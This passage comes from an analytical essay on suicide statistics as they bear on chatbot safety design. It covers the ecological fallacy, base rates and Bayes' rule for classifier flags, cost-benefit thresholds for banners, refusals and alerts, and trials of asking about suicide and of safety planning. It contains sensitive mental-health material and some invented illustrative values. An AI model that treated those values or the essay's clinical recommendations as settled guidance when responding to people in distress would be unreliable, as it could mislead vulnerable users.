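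The helpline rule's causal claim that giving people the number makes them safer should be grouped with the forecasts. A therapist sees how a patient reacts when she gives him the number, but she rarely learns whether he called and never learns what he would have done without it.

### What group figures hide about a person

A pattern that holds across groups may not hold for the individuals in them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. The classic demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across groups with correlations across individuals.

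| Pair of traits | Among individuals | Across 48 states | Across 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born and illiterate | +0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Black and illiterate | +0.203 | +0.773 | +0.946 |

By Robinson's counts, 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, presumably because immigrants tended to settle where native-born people were more literate. The correlation between race and illiteracy had the same sign at both levels, but it was more than four times as large across regions as among individuals.

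Population totals don't show how many people belong to two groups at once. Among New England residents aged ten or over, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. About 4,000 were both, but the totals alone would have allowed any number from zero to 76,000.

Robinson also derived the exact relation. Let *T* be the correlation among all individuals, *W* the average correlation among individuals within each area, and *u* and *v* measures from 0 to 1 of how strongly each trait clusters by area. The correlation across areas is then

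*E* = [*T* − *W* × √((1 − *u*²)(1 − *v*²))] ÷ (*u* × *v*)

With invented values of 0.10 for *T*, 0.15 for *W* and 0.3 for both *u* and *v*, *E* is about −0.41. *E* can be negative while *T* is positive only if the link is stronger within areas than in the whole population. Robinson thought this never happens in practice, but his own figures for immigrants imply that it does.

Many studies of suicide compare places. Yu and colleagues, for instance, found a smaller seasonal swing in suicides where unemployment was high. This finding does not show that a user who has just lost his job is less affected by the season than one who hasn't.

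Studies that follow individuals avoid this fallacy, but their yearly rates can't show on which days a person is in danger. A long-term risk factor, such as being male or having a past suicide attempt, identifies a group with a higher death rate over years, whereas an immediate warning sign, such as saying goodbye or looking for a method, suggests danger within hours or days. Even in the recent self-harm cohort, the yearly rate averages about one death per 83,000 people per day, though the danger is surely concentrated on certain days.

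Turner and colleagues stress that suicidal intent fluctuates, so it may have passed by the time a clinician asks about it and may return soon afterwards. A chatbot could in principle notice such a change because it receives messages through the night. But OpenAI describes recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals can be subtle or spread across otherwise ordinary messages. A rule that tells a model to weigh a user's age and sex would use better-documented facts, but those facts don't show whether that user's intent is changing.

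Death records can also mislead, because somebody has to decide whether a death was intended, and an overdose with no note may be recorded as an accident or as undetermined. If officials miss the same share of suicides everywhere and every year, trends and comparisons are still valid. But if one county's coroner requires stronger proof of intent than another's, part of the difference between the counties' suicide rates comes from those standards. National figures can also stay provisional for months, during which a developer may have replaced its model several times. Death certificates do not normally mention whether the person used a chatbot.

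### From national rates to chatbot users

Even a perfectly accurate national rate can mislead, because the people who use a chatbot are a different group from the national population. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied a population rate to ChatGPT's users in September 2025. In The Guardian's *ChatGPT may start alerting authorities about youngsters considering suicide, says CEO* (2025), he reasons that 15,000 people die by suicide each week and about 10% of the world uses ChatGPT, so about 1,500 of its users die by suicide every week. He added that "they probably talked about it."

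The first step assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. They may well differ from the world's population in age, income, country and health, all of which could affect the rate, and the true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, sex or country with its 0.15% estimate, so outsiders cannot adjust the calculation.

The second step is weaker. Many people who die never expressed suicidal thoughts to anyone who could report it, and those who used ChatGPT may not have confided in it. OpenAI's own figure of 0.15% allows a rough check. With 700 million users, that is 1.05 million people a week. If all 1,500 deaths were among them, 143 in every 100,000 would die within the week. The average in the self-harm cohort was about 8 per 100,000 a week. A rate 17 times as high is possible, because the danger may be greatest just after someone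 states a plan. But it seems more likely that 1,500 is too high, or that many of these people said nothing explicit to ChatGPT that week.

Altman's estimate is reasonable grounds for taking the problem seriously. But it would be a poor basis for setting a threshold or judging whether a rule works, because it would stay at 1,500 however well or badly the model behaved.

### Most deaths may come from users nobody flags

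The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Turner and colleagues apply this idea to a Swedish study of 48,649 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt and followed for 21 to 31 years. Of those whose attempt had involved a less lethal method, a comparatively low 10.5% later died by suicide, but they were 83.8% of the group and accounted for 74.4% of the deaths. The 73.6% who had no psychiatric diagnosis at the time of the attempt accounted for 51.2% of the deaths.

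Everyone in that study had already attempted suicide, so even the "low-risk" patients were at far higher risk than the public. Among chatbot users the imbalance could be greater. If a system flags a share *f* of users, and they have *R* times the risk of the rest, then

flagged users' share of all deaths = *fR* ÷ (*fR* + 1 − *f*)

| Share of users flagged | Relative risk of flagged users | Their share of deaths |
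|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 37 | 5% |
| 0.15% | 200 | 23% |
| 2% | 37 | 43% |

The first row combines OpenAI's weekly share with the relative risk in the self-harm cohort, although neither number was meant for this purpose. Over a year, the share of users flagged at least once would be well above 0.15%, which moves the answer towards the third row. With a relative risk of 37, a system would have to flag about 2.6% of users before those flagged accounted for half of the deaths. These calculations don't show how well any system can identify people at such high risk.

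A rule that applies only after a flag can't help users who are never flagged, so it could greatly improve the flagged conversations and still fail to prevent most deaths. Measures that reach everyone include refusing to describe methods no matter who asks, responding decently to ordinary loneliness, and the break reminders that OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions. On the first row's assumptions, lowering every user's risk by about 5% would prevent as many deaths as saving every flagged user.

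Some evidence supports offering help widely, but it comes from health services. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* describes a World Health Organization trial that randomised 1,867 people in five countries to usual treatment or to a short programme of education and follow-up. Fewer people died in the programme group over 18 months. Turner and colleagues report a 35% reduction in repeat presentations for suicide attempts among people placed on a standard care pathway in an Australian service, whatever their risk category. As numbers grew, staff found it hard to complete every part of the pathway. A model can give a careful reply to millions of people without that strain, but nobody has shown that such a reply lowers the risk of suicide.

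*A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* adds a condition to Rose's argument. In that model, lowering a small risk across the healthy population prevents more suicides than lowering the risk among the mentally ill, but in practice this holds only if the first is at least as feasible as the second. Lowering risk among healthy users may be less feasible for a chatbot, because a request for a pasta recipe gives it nothing definite to respond to, unlike a description of a suicide plan.

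A universal measure that greatly benefits a population may also offer little to each person in it. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* uses "prevention paradox" in this sense, which was Rose's original one, while Turner and colleagues use the name for the arithmetic above. At the US suicide rate of 13.7 per 100,000 a year, a 5% reduction would save about seven people in a population of one million, and everyone else would experience only the inconvenience. In the terms of the helpline inequality, the annoyance now falls on nearly everyone, so a universal measure has to be very unobtrusive. A helpline number in the app's menu might be unobtrusive enough, but a banner on every chat would not.

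A break reminder looks nearly useless to a clinician picturing one user, while an epidemiologist adds up its tiny effects over millions of people. A developer can use both a rule for flagged users and a light measure for everyone, as long as it doesn't assume that the rule covers the whole problem.

### Cases without a denominator

Developers also have a biased sample, because they hear about failures from users' complaints, journalists and courts. The Guardian describes a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawyer alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him for months. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI then announced 120 days of planned changes and began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models.

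A single case can show that a failure is possible and how it came about, for instance that safeguards weakened over a long conversation. For a hard rule, such as never helping with self-harm, one breach is enough to show that something needs repair. But a single case cannot show how often the failure occurs, because that requires knowing how many conversations could have gone wrong in the same way.

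This matters most when developers set thresholds. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that in "some cases" the company's classifier had underestimated the severity of a message and let content through, and that the company was tuning its thresholds in response. Twenty such misses would be alarming in 100 conversations but very few in a million. The company would also need to know how many harmless conversations the new setting interrupts. Those interruptions leave little trace, because a novelist who gives up on a scene after repeated warnings is unlikely to report it. Users who feel better after a good reply rarely report that either. Incident reports alone will therefore push a developer towards more caution, whether or not it helps.

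Lawsuits are an even narrower selection. A family has to find the conversations, connect them with the death and get a lawyer, so people who lived alone or deleted their chats are likely to be missing. This also makes counts of lawsuits hard to interpret. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) notes that a California court has combined a number of mental health cases and that lawyers plan to file more. More filings could reflect more harm, more publicity or more users. ChatGPT went from about 700 million weekly users in September 2025 to over 900 million in February 2026, so incidents would have risen by nearly 30% even if the rate per user had stayed constant. OpenAI also says that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, it has an interest in saying so, but the point applies to any account written by one side.

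Unlike outsiders, a developer could use its own logs to count how many users write a particular sentence, but it rarely learns what happened to them after the chat ended. Coroners record deaths but don't know how many users wrote the sentence. Calculating what share of those users go on to die would require linking the two kinds of record, which would mean matching private conversations to named people.

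Developers also test their models on selected conversations, and here the selection is deliberate. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders scored its October 2025 model at 91% compliance and the previous version at 77%. OpenAI chose conversations likely to provoke bad replies, so, as it points out, the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

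The improvement may also be overstated. OpenAI built its newer tests, on emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Models can answer the same message differently, so some of those failures were probably bad luck, and a new model would do better on them even if it were no better overall. The same regression to the mean makes an ineffective therapy look successful. OpenAI's estimate that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real traffic avoids this flaw, but it depends on the company's system finding the relevant conversations.

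## Judging individual risk when true cases are rare

When a user mentions suicide, a developer needs a way to judge how much danger that user is in. A clinician can read the message and draw on her experience, or a formula can combine features of the message using fixed weights. Psychologists have compared these two methods since the 1950s, and the formula usually does at least as well. Neither predicts suicide well, largely because suicide is rare. Suicidal messages are also rare, which limits what a chatbot's classifier can do.

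### Clinicians against formulas

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, started the dispute in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed twenty studies that compared skilled people with simple statistical models at tasks such as predicting grades or parole violations. The models consistently did as well or better. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes Kahneman as saying that clinical psychologists reacted with "hostility and disbelief".

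In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl considered a comparison between clinicians and a formula fair only if both used the same information and the formula was tested on cases that weren't used to build it. In one study they describe, 29 judges used a personality test to classify 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them reached 67%. A formula that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. Formulas do better partly because they always give the same answer for the same case, while a clinician's answer can change when she is tired.

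The largest comparison is *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* by William Grove and colleagues (2000), which pooled 136 psychological and medical studies. "Mechanical" here means any method that is fully reproducible and needs no expert interpretation, according to *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout*. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data.

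Statistical models have a consistent but small advantage over human judgement. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* puts it at 0.12 standard deviations across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* cautions that results pooled from such different fields are hard to apply to a clinic. It also notes that simple rules of thumb, which some researchers propose as models of human judgement, have sometimes beaten statistical models.

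The best-known argument for clinicians comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, which has no weight for broken legs because they hardly ever occur in the data. Chatbot users can supply equally decisive facts. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, who explained a private code in which black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react, though a person who remembered the explanation would have understood.

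Clinicians see too many exceptions to the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl report that clinicians who could override a formula made more wrong corrections than right ones, so they would have done better to follow it. Overrides should probably be limited to facts as plain as the colour code.

Clinicians also point out that an assessment is a way to gather information as well as to predict. A patient may tell a trusted therapist something he would never put on a form, and a formula can use only information that someone has collected. This is a good reason to have clinicians gather the facts, but it doesn't show that they combine those facts better than a formula does. Several scholars have proposed that people choose which variables matter and models combine them.

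A developer can follow that division by asking clinicians which remarks to look for and fitting a classifier to set the weights. But Meehl's models learned from outcomes, such as who violated parole, while a chatbot's classifier usually learns from people's labels. It can apply the labellers' judgement more consistently than they do, but if they are all mistaken about a warning sign, it will reproduce their mistake.

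### Predicting suicide

Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2017). They measured prediction partly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Individual risk factors scored below 0.6 for suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths, and prediction had not improved over that time. Studies rarely tested several factors in combination, so a computer might still do better by using many of them at once.

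Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, tested that possibility using 53 studies covering 35 million records. The table compares their results for studies that followed a group over time with those of two earlier meta-analyses. Woodford and colleagues (2019) pooled eight studies of clinicians who classified patients as high or low risk without a tool, and Carter and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of risk scales. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a method flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

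| Method | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of "high-risk" people who had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without a tool | Self-harm | 31% | 85% | 22% |
| Risk scales | Self-harm | – | – | 26% |
| Risk scales | Suicide | – | – | 5.5% |
| Machine learning | Self-harm | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Machine learning | Suicide | 45% | 95% | 6% |

All of these methods perform poorly. Machine learning algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and about 94% of the people they classified as high-risk did not die by suicide during follow-up. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older risk scales.

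The last column can mislead because it makes clinicians look better than machine learning at predicting self-harm. The clinicians were judging patients among whom self-harm was far more common. The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), removes most of the effect of that difference by measuring how much a flag raises the odds of self-harm. Calculated from the figures above, it is about 2 for clinicians and 9 for machine learning. These ratios come from different patients in different studies, so they don't directly test one method against the other.

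Some published results look much better than this. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues found a sensitivity of 82% and an AUC of 0.93 in case-control studies, where researchers select people who have already had the outcome and others for comparison. Many such studies use half cases and half controls. In that kind of sample, 91% of the people flagged by a test with a likelihood ratio of 10 are true cases. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, of whom 2% die by suicide within a year, the same test would be right about 17% of those it flagged, and in the general population about 0.1%. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. Reviews of studies in teenagers show a similar pattern. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a respectable AUC of 0.84 for attempts, but the models caught only 51% of cases of self-injury without suicidal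 intent.

Results like these informed the 2022 self-harm guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In it, NICE tells clinicians not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. Instead, after an episode of self-harm, a mental health professional should talk with the patient about why it happened and what care they need, and make sure they are offered it.

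According to *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, critics of prediction models object that false positives expose patients to intrusion or coercion, and that low scores falsely reassure clinicians about people who will die. In response, the paper, which presents a model for US veterans, raises the question of whether clinicians' own evaluations are any more accurate. The figures in the table indicate that they are not.

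An inaccurate test can also be worth using if the help it allocates is cheap. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a programme of contact and follow-up was cost-effective if the test used to allocate it had a sensitivity of at least 17%, at a specificity of 95%. Cognitive behavioural therapy required a sensitivity of 36%. The pooled algorithms meet both thresholds, but Spittal and colleagues object that most future cases would still score too low to receive any help.

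Both sides can be right, because much depends on how a low score affects a patient's care. A hospital that uses the score to send some patients home without care fails more than half of those who will die. If it instead assesses everyone properly and uses the score only to add a phone call, a patient the score misses loses much less. A chatbot rule can likewise give every user who mentions suicide a careful reply, whether or not a classifier has flagged them.

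### How rare the cases are on a chatbot

A chatbot's classifier only has to recognise signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in what someone has written, which is easier than predicting death, but these signs are rare. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

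OpenAI does not seem to have updated either figure. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) still uses the 0.15%, and notes that as of May 2026 there was no comparable figure for Google's Gemini. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that the share amounted to about 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed over 1 billion weekly users, which would raise the number to 1.5 million if the share had stayed the same. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

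The definition alone can greatly change such an estimate. McBain and colleagues, whose study epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises, ran one classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They counted 0.21% as related to mental health if a real, identifiable person had to be seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% if any mental health content was enough. Classifier errors can also distort the result. Their classifier had a specificity of 95%, and if that applies to the broader definition, false positives alone could produce a figure of nearly 5%. OpenAI's estimate is even more vulnerable to false positives, because a system with 99.9% specificity would flag 0.1% of users even if nobody were suicidal.

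### How many flags are correct

If 0.15% of a million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, that is 1,500 people, and the other 998,500 show none. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of the 1,500, along with 1% of the others, or 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 flags would be correct.

This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is

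share of flags that are correct = *s* × *p* ÷ [*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The table also applies it to single messages.

| What the system checks | Base rate | Specificity | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users over a week | 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
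| Users over a week | 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Messages | 0.05% | 99% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Messages | 0.05% | 99.9% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |

Nearly all of the improvement in the share of correct flags has to come from higher specificity. If the classifier in the first row caught every case, that share would rise only from 12% to 13%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

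When a classifier checks every message, false flags accumulate. At 99.9% specificity, a user who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because some users, such as a novelist working on a dark scene, will set off the classifier repeatedly while others never do. Fewer users are affected as a result, but the annoyance falls mostly on people who write about death.

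Stamatis and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes Ash, had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how a language model had judged them. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, plus five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% and 55% of its flags were correct. With only six true cases, the real sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

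Ash's base rate was 1%, as one might expect of a mental health product. At ChatGPT's base rate of 0.15%, an equally accurate classifier would be right in only about 15% of its flags. So a developer who buys a classifier based on a trial in a clinic or therapy app should recalculate how often its flags would be correct before using it on the general public.

A correct flag means only that the user really did express suicidal planning or intent, not that the user will die. If the 1,350 correctly flagged users had the same risk as the people in the self-harm cohort described earlier, about six of them would die by suicide within the year. Even at five times that risk, about 98% would survive the year.

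This also limits how far the NICE guidance applies to chatbots. NICE objects to predicting risk and using the predictions to decide who gets care, whereas a flag of this kind records something the person has said. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. A hospital can do this while doubting that anyone can predict which of those patients will die by suicide. But a developer who labels flagged users "high risk" and everyone else "low risk" is making the kind of prediction NICE objects to.

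### When a flag is a good enough reason to act

Whether 12% is too low depends on what the developer does with the flag. Let *p* now be the probability that this user needs the action, *B* the benefit of acting if they do, and *H* the harm of acting if they don't. Acting brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. It is worth doing when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

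which rearranges to

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a threshold of this kind for doctors in 1975. It depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the benefit to someone who needs the action is 99 times the harm to someone who doesn't, the developer should act at any probability above 1%. The helpline inequality from the first section is the same formula with *B* = *h* × *k* and *H* = *a*.

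The values of *H* and *B* in the next table are invented, and people will reasonably disagree about them.

| Action | *H* | *B* | Act above | Is a flag that is 12% likely to be correct enough? | Is 57% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline banner | 1 | 99 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse details of a method | 1 | 19 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Alert a third party | 2 | 3 | 40% | No | Yes |

A banner only briefly irritates an unaffected user, so the threshold for showing one is very low, provided that helplines do some good. Even the message-level flags that are right 4% of the time would meet it. Anthropic's decision to show its banner for fiction about suicide therefore makes sense. The harm grows with repetition, though, so *H* is no longer 1 for a novelist who has seen the banner thirty times.

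Whether a refusal is justified depends on what the model refuses. Few people have a pressing need for details of a suicide method, and those who ask for them are surely more often at risk than the average user, so the relevant *p* is well above 0.15%. If even the least worrying person who asks is above the threshold, the developer can refuse everyone without using a classifier, so a hard rule can follow from the same arithmetic. Refusing to talk about suicide is very different, because it may leave a suicidal user feeling rejected and so make *B* negative.

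Alerting someone else can do serious harm. It exposes a private conversation, the person alerted may be part of the problem, and a user who finds out may never confide in anything again. The benefit can also be very large. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. For someone in her position, an alert might have been the only way anyone else would find out. But *B* has to be the average benefit over everyone who expresses suicidal intent, and most of them would have survived without an alert.

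Human review is one way to raise the share of correct alerts from 12% to above 40%. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they pass on 1,215 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 71% of the alerts are right. But the system as a whole then catches 81% of cases instead of 90%. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert of this type, in which trained staff review each case before the company notifies a person the user has chosen. Choosing the person in advance also lowers *H*. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

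If the 99% classifier screened all of a billion weekly users, it would produce about 11 million flags to review each week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with what it has to read.

Strict thresholds also miss cases, and outsiders have little idea how many. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent, and no parent alert arrived. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which cites Reuters, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers say some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to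 activate. A parent reassured by the absence of an alert is in much the same position as a clinician reassured by a low risk score.

The threshold applies to each user's own probability, which can differ greatly from the average. Suppose that the 2,000 highest-scoring of the 11,335 flagged users include 1,200 of the 1,350 true cases. Flags are then correct for 60% of that group and less than 2% of the remaining 9,335 users. The developer could consider an alert for the first group and show the second only the banner, instead of choosing one cut-off for everything.

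This works only if the classifier's scores are real probabilities, and often they are not. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of suicidal and harmless conversations, a score of 0.9 means that the user's odds of being suicidal are nine times the base odds, not that the probability is 90%. With a base rate of 0.15%, the actual probability is about 1.3%, which is just enough to show the banner but far too low to justify calling the user's mother.

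## Clinical beliefs that were put to the test

To use the thresholds in the previous section, a developer must know how much good an action does. For actions such as asking about suicide or giving a helpline number, developers mostly rely on what clinicians believe. Researchers have tested some of these beliefs, including six that affect what a model should say to someone in distress.

### Asking about suicide plants the idea

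Some doctors avoid asking depressed patients about suicide because they fear giving them the idea. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 170 German family doctors, 23% of whom would not ask elderly patients for this reason. In another survey, a third of 103 English general practitioners thought such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. According to *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of ethics committee members surveyed in 2015 worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

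The fear can persist in people who know the textbook answer. In *Practitioners' perspective*, a study of cancer-care staff, one participant rejected the belief on a questionnaire but then told an interviewer that asking might give a patient the idea.

In 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,342 American high-school students to test the belief that asking about suicide does harm. They asked a random half about suicide and the other half about something else, then asked everyone about suicide two days later. The students who had already answered the suicide questions were no more distressed than the others, and Dazzi and colleagues report that they were less distressed.

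A later trial in four London general practices used the same design with 443 patients who had signs of depression. About two weeks afterwards, 28.0% of those asked about suicide felt that life was not worth living, compared with 24.1% of those asked about health and lifestyle. Chance could easily explain the gap. The odds ratio was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.98, and it fell to 0.88 after adjustment for factors such as the patients' general mental health.

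The results of meta-analyses are consistent with these trials. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress. They want more trials with a low risk of bias before considering the question settled.

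Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. The evidence for this is weaker, because several of their 13 papers tested help such as telephone counselling or a school prevention programme, and that help may explain the improvement. In another paper, suicidal thoughts fell most among the teenagers who had the most at the start, which regression to the mean would produce anyway.

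An average of zero could also hide harm to a few people. One study that Dazzi and colleagues describe followed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts. Suicidality rose during 125 of 764 assessment sessions and fell during 134. That looks like ordinary fluctuation, but the questions may still have upset some of the women. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a reply to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can ever rule out a suicide after such a question. That is true, but the same holds for a conversation that avoided the subject. The size of the trials is a more serious limit. The London researchers would have needed more than a million participants to detect a change in self-harm over two weeks.

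A model should therefore ask directly when a message hints at suicide, for example "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The wording probably matters. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research in which doctors' phrasing biased the answers. A question like "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" invites a no. The trials don't cover a chatbot that asks the same user every night, or one that has no useful response when the user says yes.

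### A promise not to harm oneself protects

In a no-suicide contract, a patient promises a clinician, aloud or in writing, not to attempt suicide and usually to seek help in a crisis. The idea is that people try to keep their word, and that refusing to promise shows that a patient is in danger.

No-suicide contracts were once routine. Drew found that 66 of 84 hospitals used them (*No-Suicide Contracts to Prevent Suicidal Behavior in Inpatient Psychiatric Settings*), as did 152 of the 267 psychiatrists who answered a postal survey (*Use of No-Suicide Contracts by Psychiatrists in Minnesota*). *Psychiatric Times* mentions a report that Minnesota's psychology board censured a psychologist for failing to obtain one, at a time when there were no controlled studies of whether the contracts worked.

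Of the 152 Minnesota psychiatrists, 41% had had a patient who died by suicide or made a serious attempt after agreeing to a contract. This figure is weak evidence against contracts because it is a share of psychiatrists rather than patients. A psychiatrist who made contracts with hundreds of suicidal people would probably see some broken even if the contracts helped.

Contracts may also do harm. *Safety Planning*, a review, warns that patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. Barbara Stanley, a psychologist who helped develop the main alternative, told HCPLive that patients see the contract as a way to make the clinician or the institution feel better.

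Stanley's alternative is the safety plan, a short list, in the patient's own words, of warning signs, things that help, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. It gives the patient steps to take and doesn't require a promise. A crisis response plan is nearly the same.

In *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk*, Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017) randomised 97 US soldiers who had come for an emergency mental health appointment. For the contract, therapists asked 32 of them whether they could keep themselves safe if they went home that day. The other 65 wrote a crisis response plan on an index card, and about half of these also discussed their reasons for living. Over six months, five soldiers in the contract group attempted suicide, compared with three of those who wrote plans, one of whom died. Allowing for dropouts, the researchers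 estimated that a plan cut the rate of attempts by 76%.

That estimate rests on eight attempts, and one or two more or fewer could have changed the conclusion. The contract group also started out worse, with 41% having already made at least two attempts, compared with 28% and 24% in the two plan groups. The result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for how suicidal the soldiers were at the start. Two of the researchers earn money training clinicians in crisis response planning. Every soldier received either a plan or a contract, so the trial cannot show whether a promise is better or worse than no promise.

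The evidence for planning itself is stronger, at least for adults. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues compared veterans treated in emergency departments who received a safety plan and follow-up calls with those who received usual care. Suicidal behaviour over six months was about 45% lower in the first group. The study was not randomised, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* says it was, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The same article cites a pooled relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behaviour among adults (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80).

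Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*. They recruited 800 people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to, and followed the 655 who were released. Half had made a safety plan with a clinician, who then phoned them over the next six months. This table gives the main results for the year after release.

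| Outcome | Standard care | Safety plan and calls |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide events per person per year | 3.11 | 1.82 |
| Suicide attempts per person per year | 2.35 | 1.06 |
| People with no suicide event | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| People with ten or more events | 8.6% | 3.5% |

"Suicide events" include attempts, preparations and related hospital stays. The first two rows show a large benefit, but the third shows that people with a plan were just as likely to have at least one event. The benefit came from fewer repeat events among people who had many. The plan had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts, and none of the three mechanisms Weinstock and colleagues tested explained much of the result.

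Results for teenagers are much less encouraging. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, pooled five studies with 619 participants and found no benefit. The relative risk for suicide attempts was 1.03, but the confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 8.88, too wide to rule out either a large reduction or a large increase in attempts.

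A model should not ask a user to promise to stay alive. "Can you promise me you'll be safe tonight?" asks for a contract and gives the user a reason to lie. Asking what has helped on other bad nights, and who they could ring, is closer to what worked in the trials. Developers shouldn't expect the trial results to carry over in full, though, because the plans in the jail trial came with a clinician and phone calls. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* directs users to a planning tool from the nonprofit Koko that takes about five minutes and involves no clinician. Anthropic accurately describes safety planning only as "widely recommended".

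### Talking through a trauma at once prevents later illness

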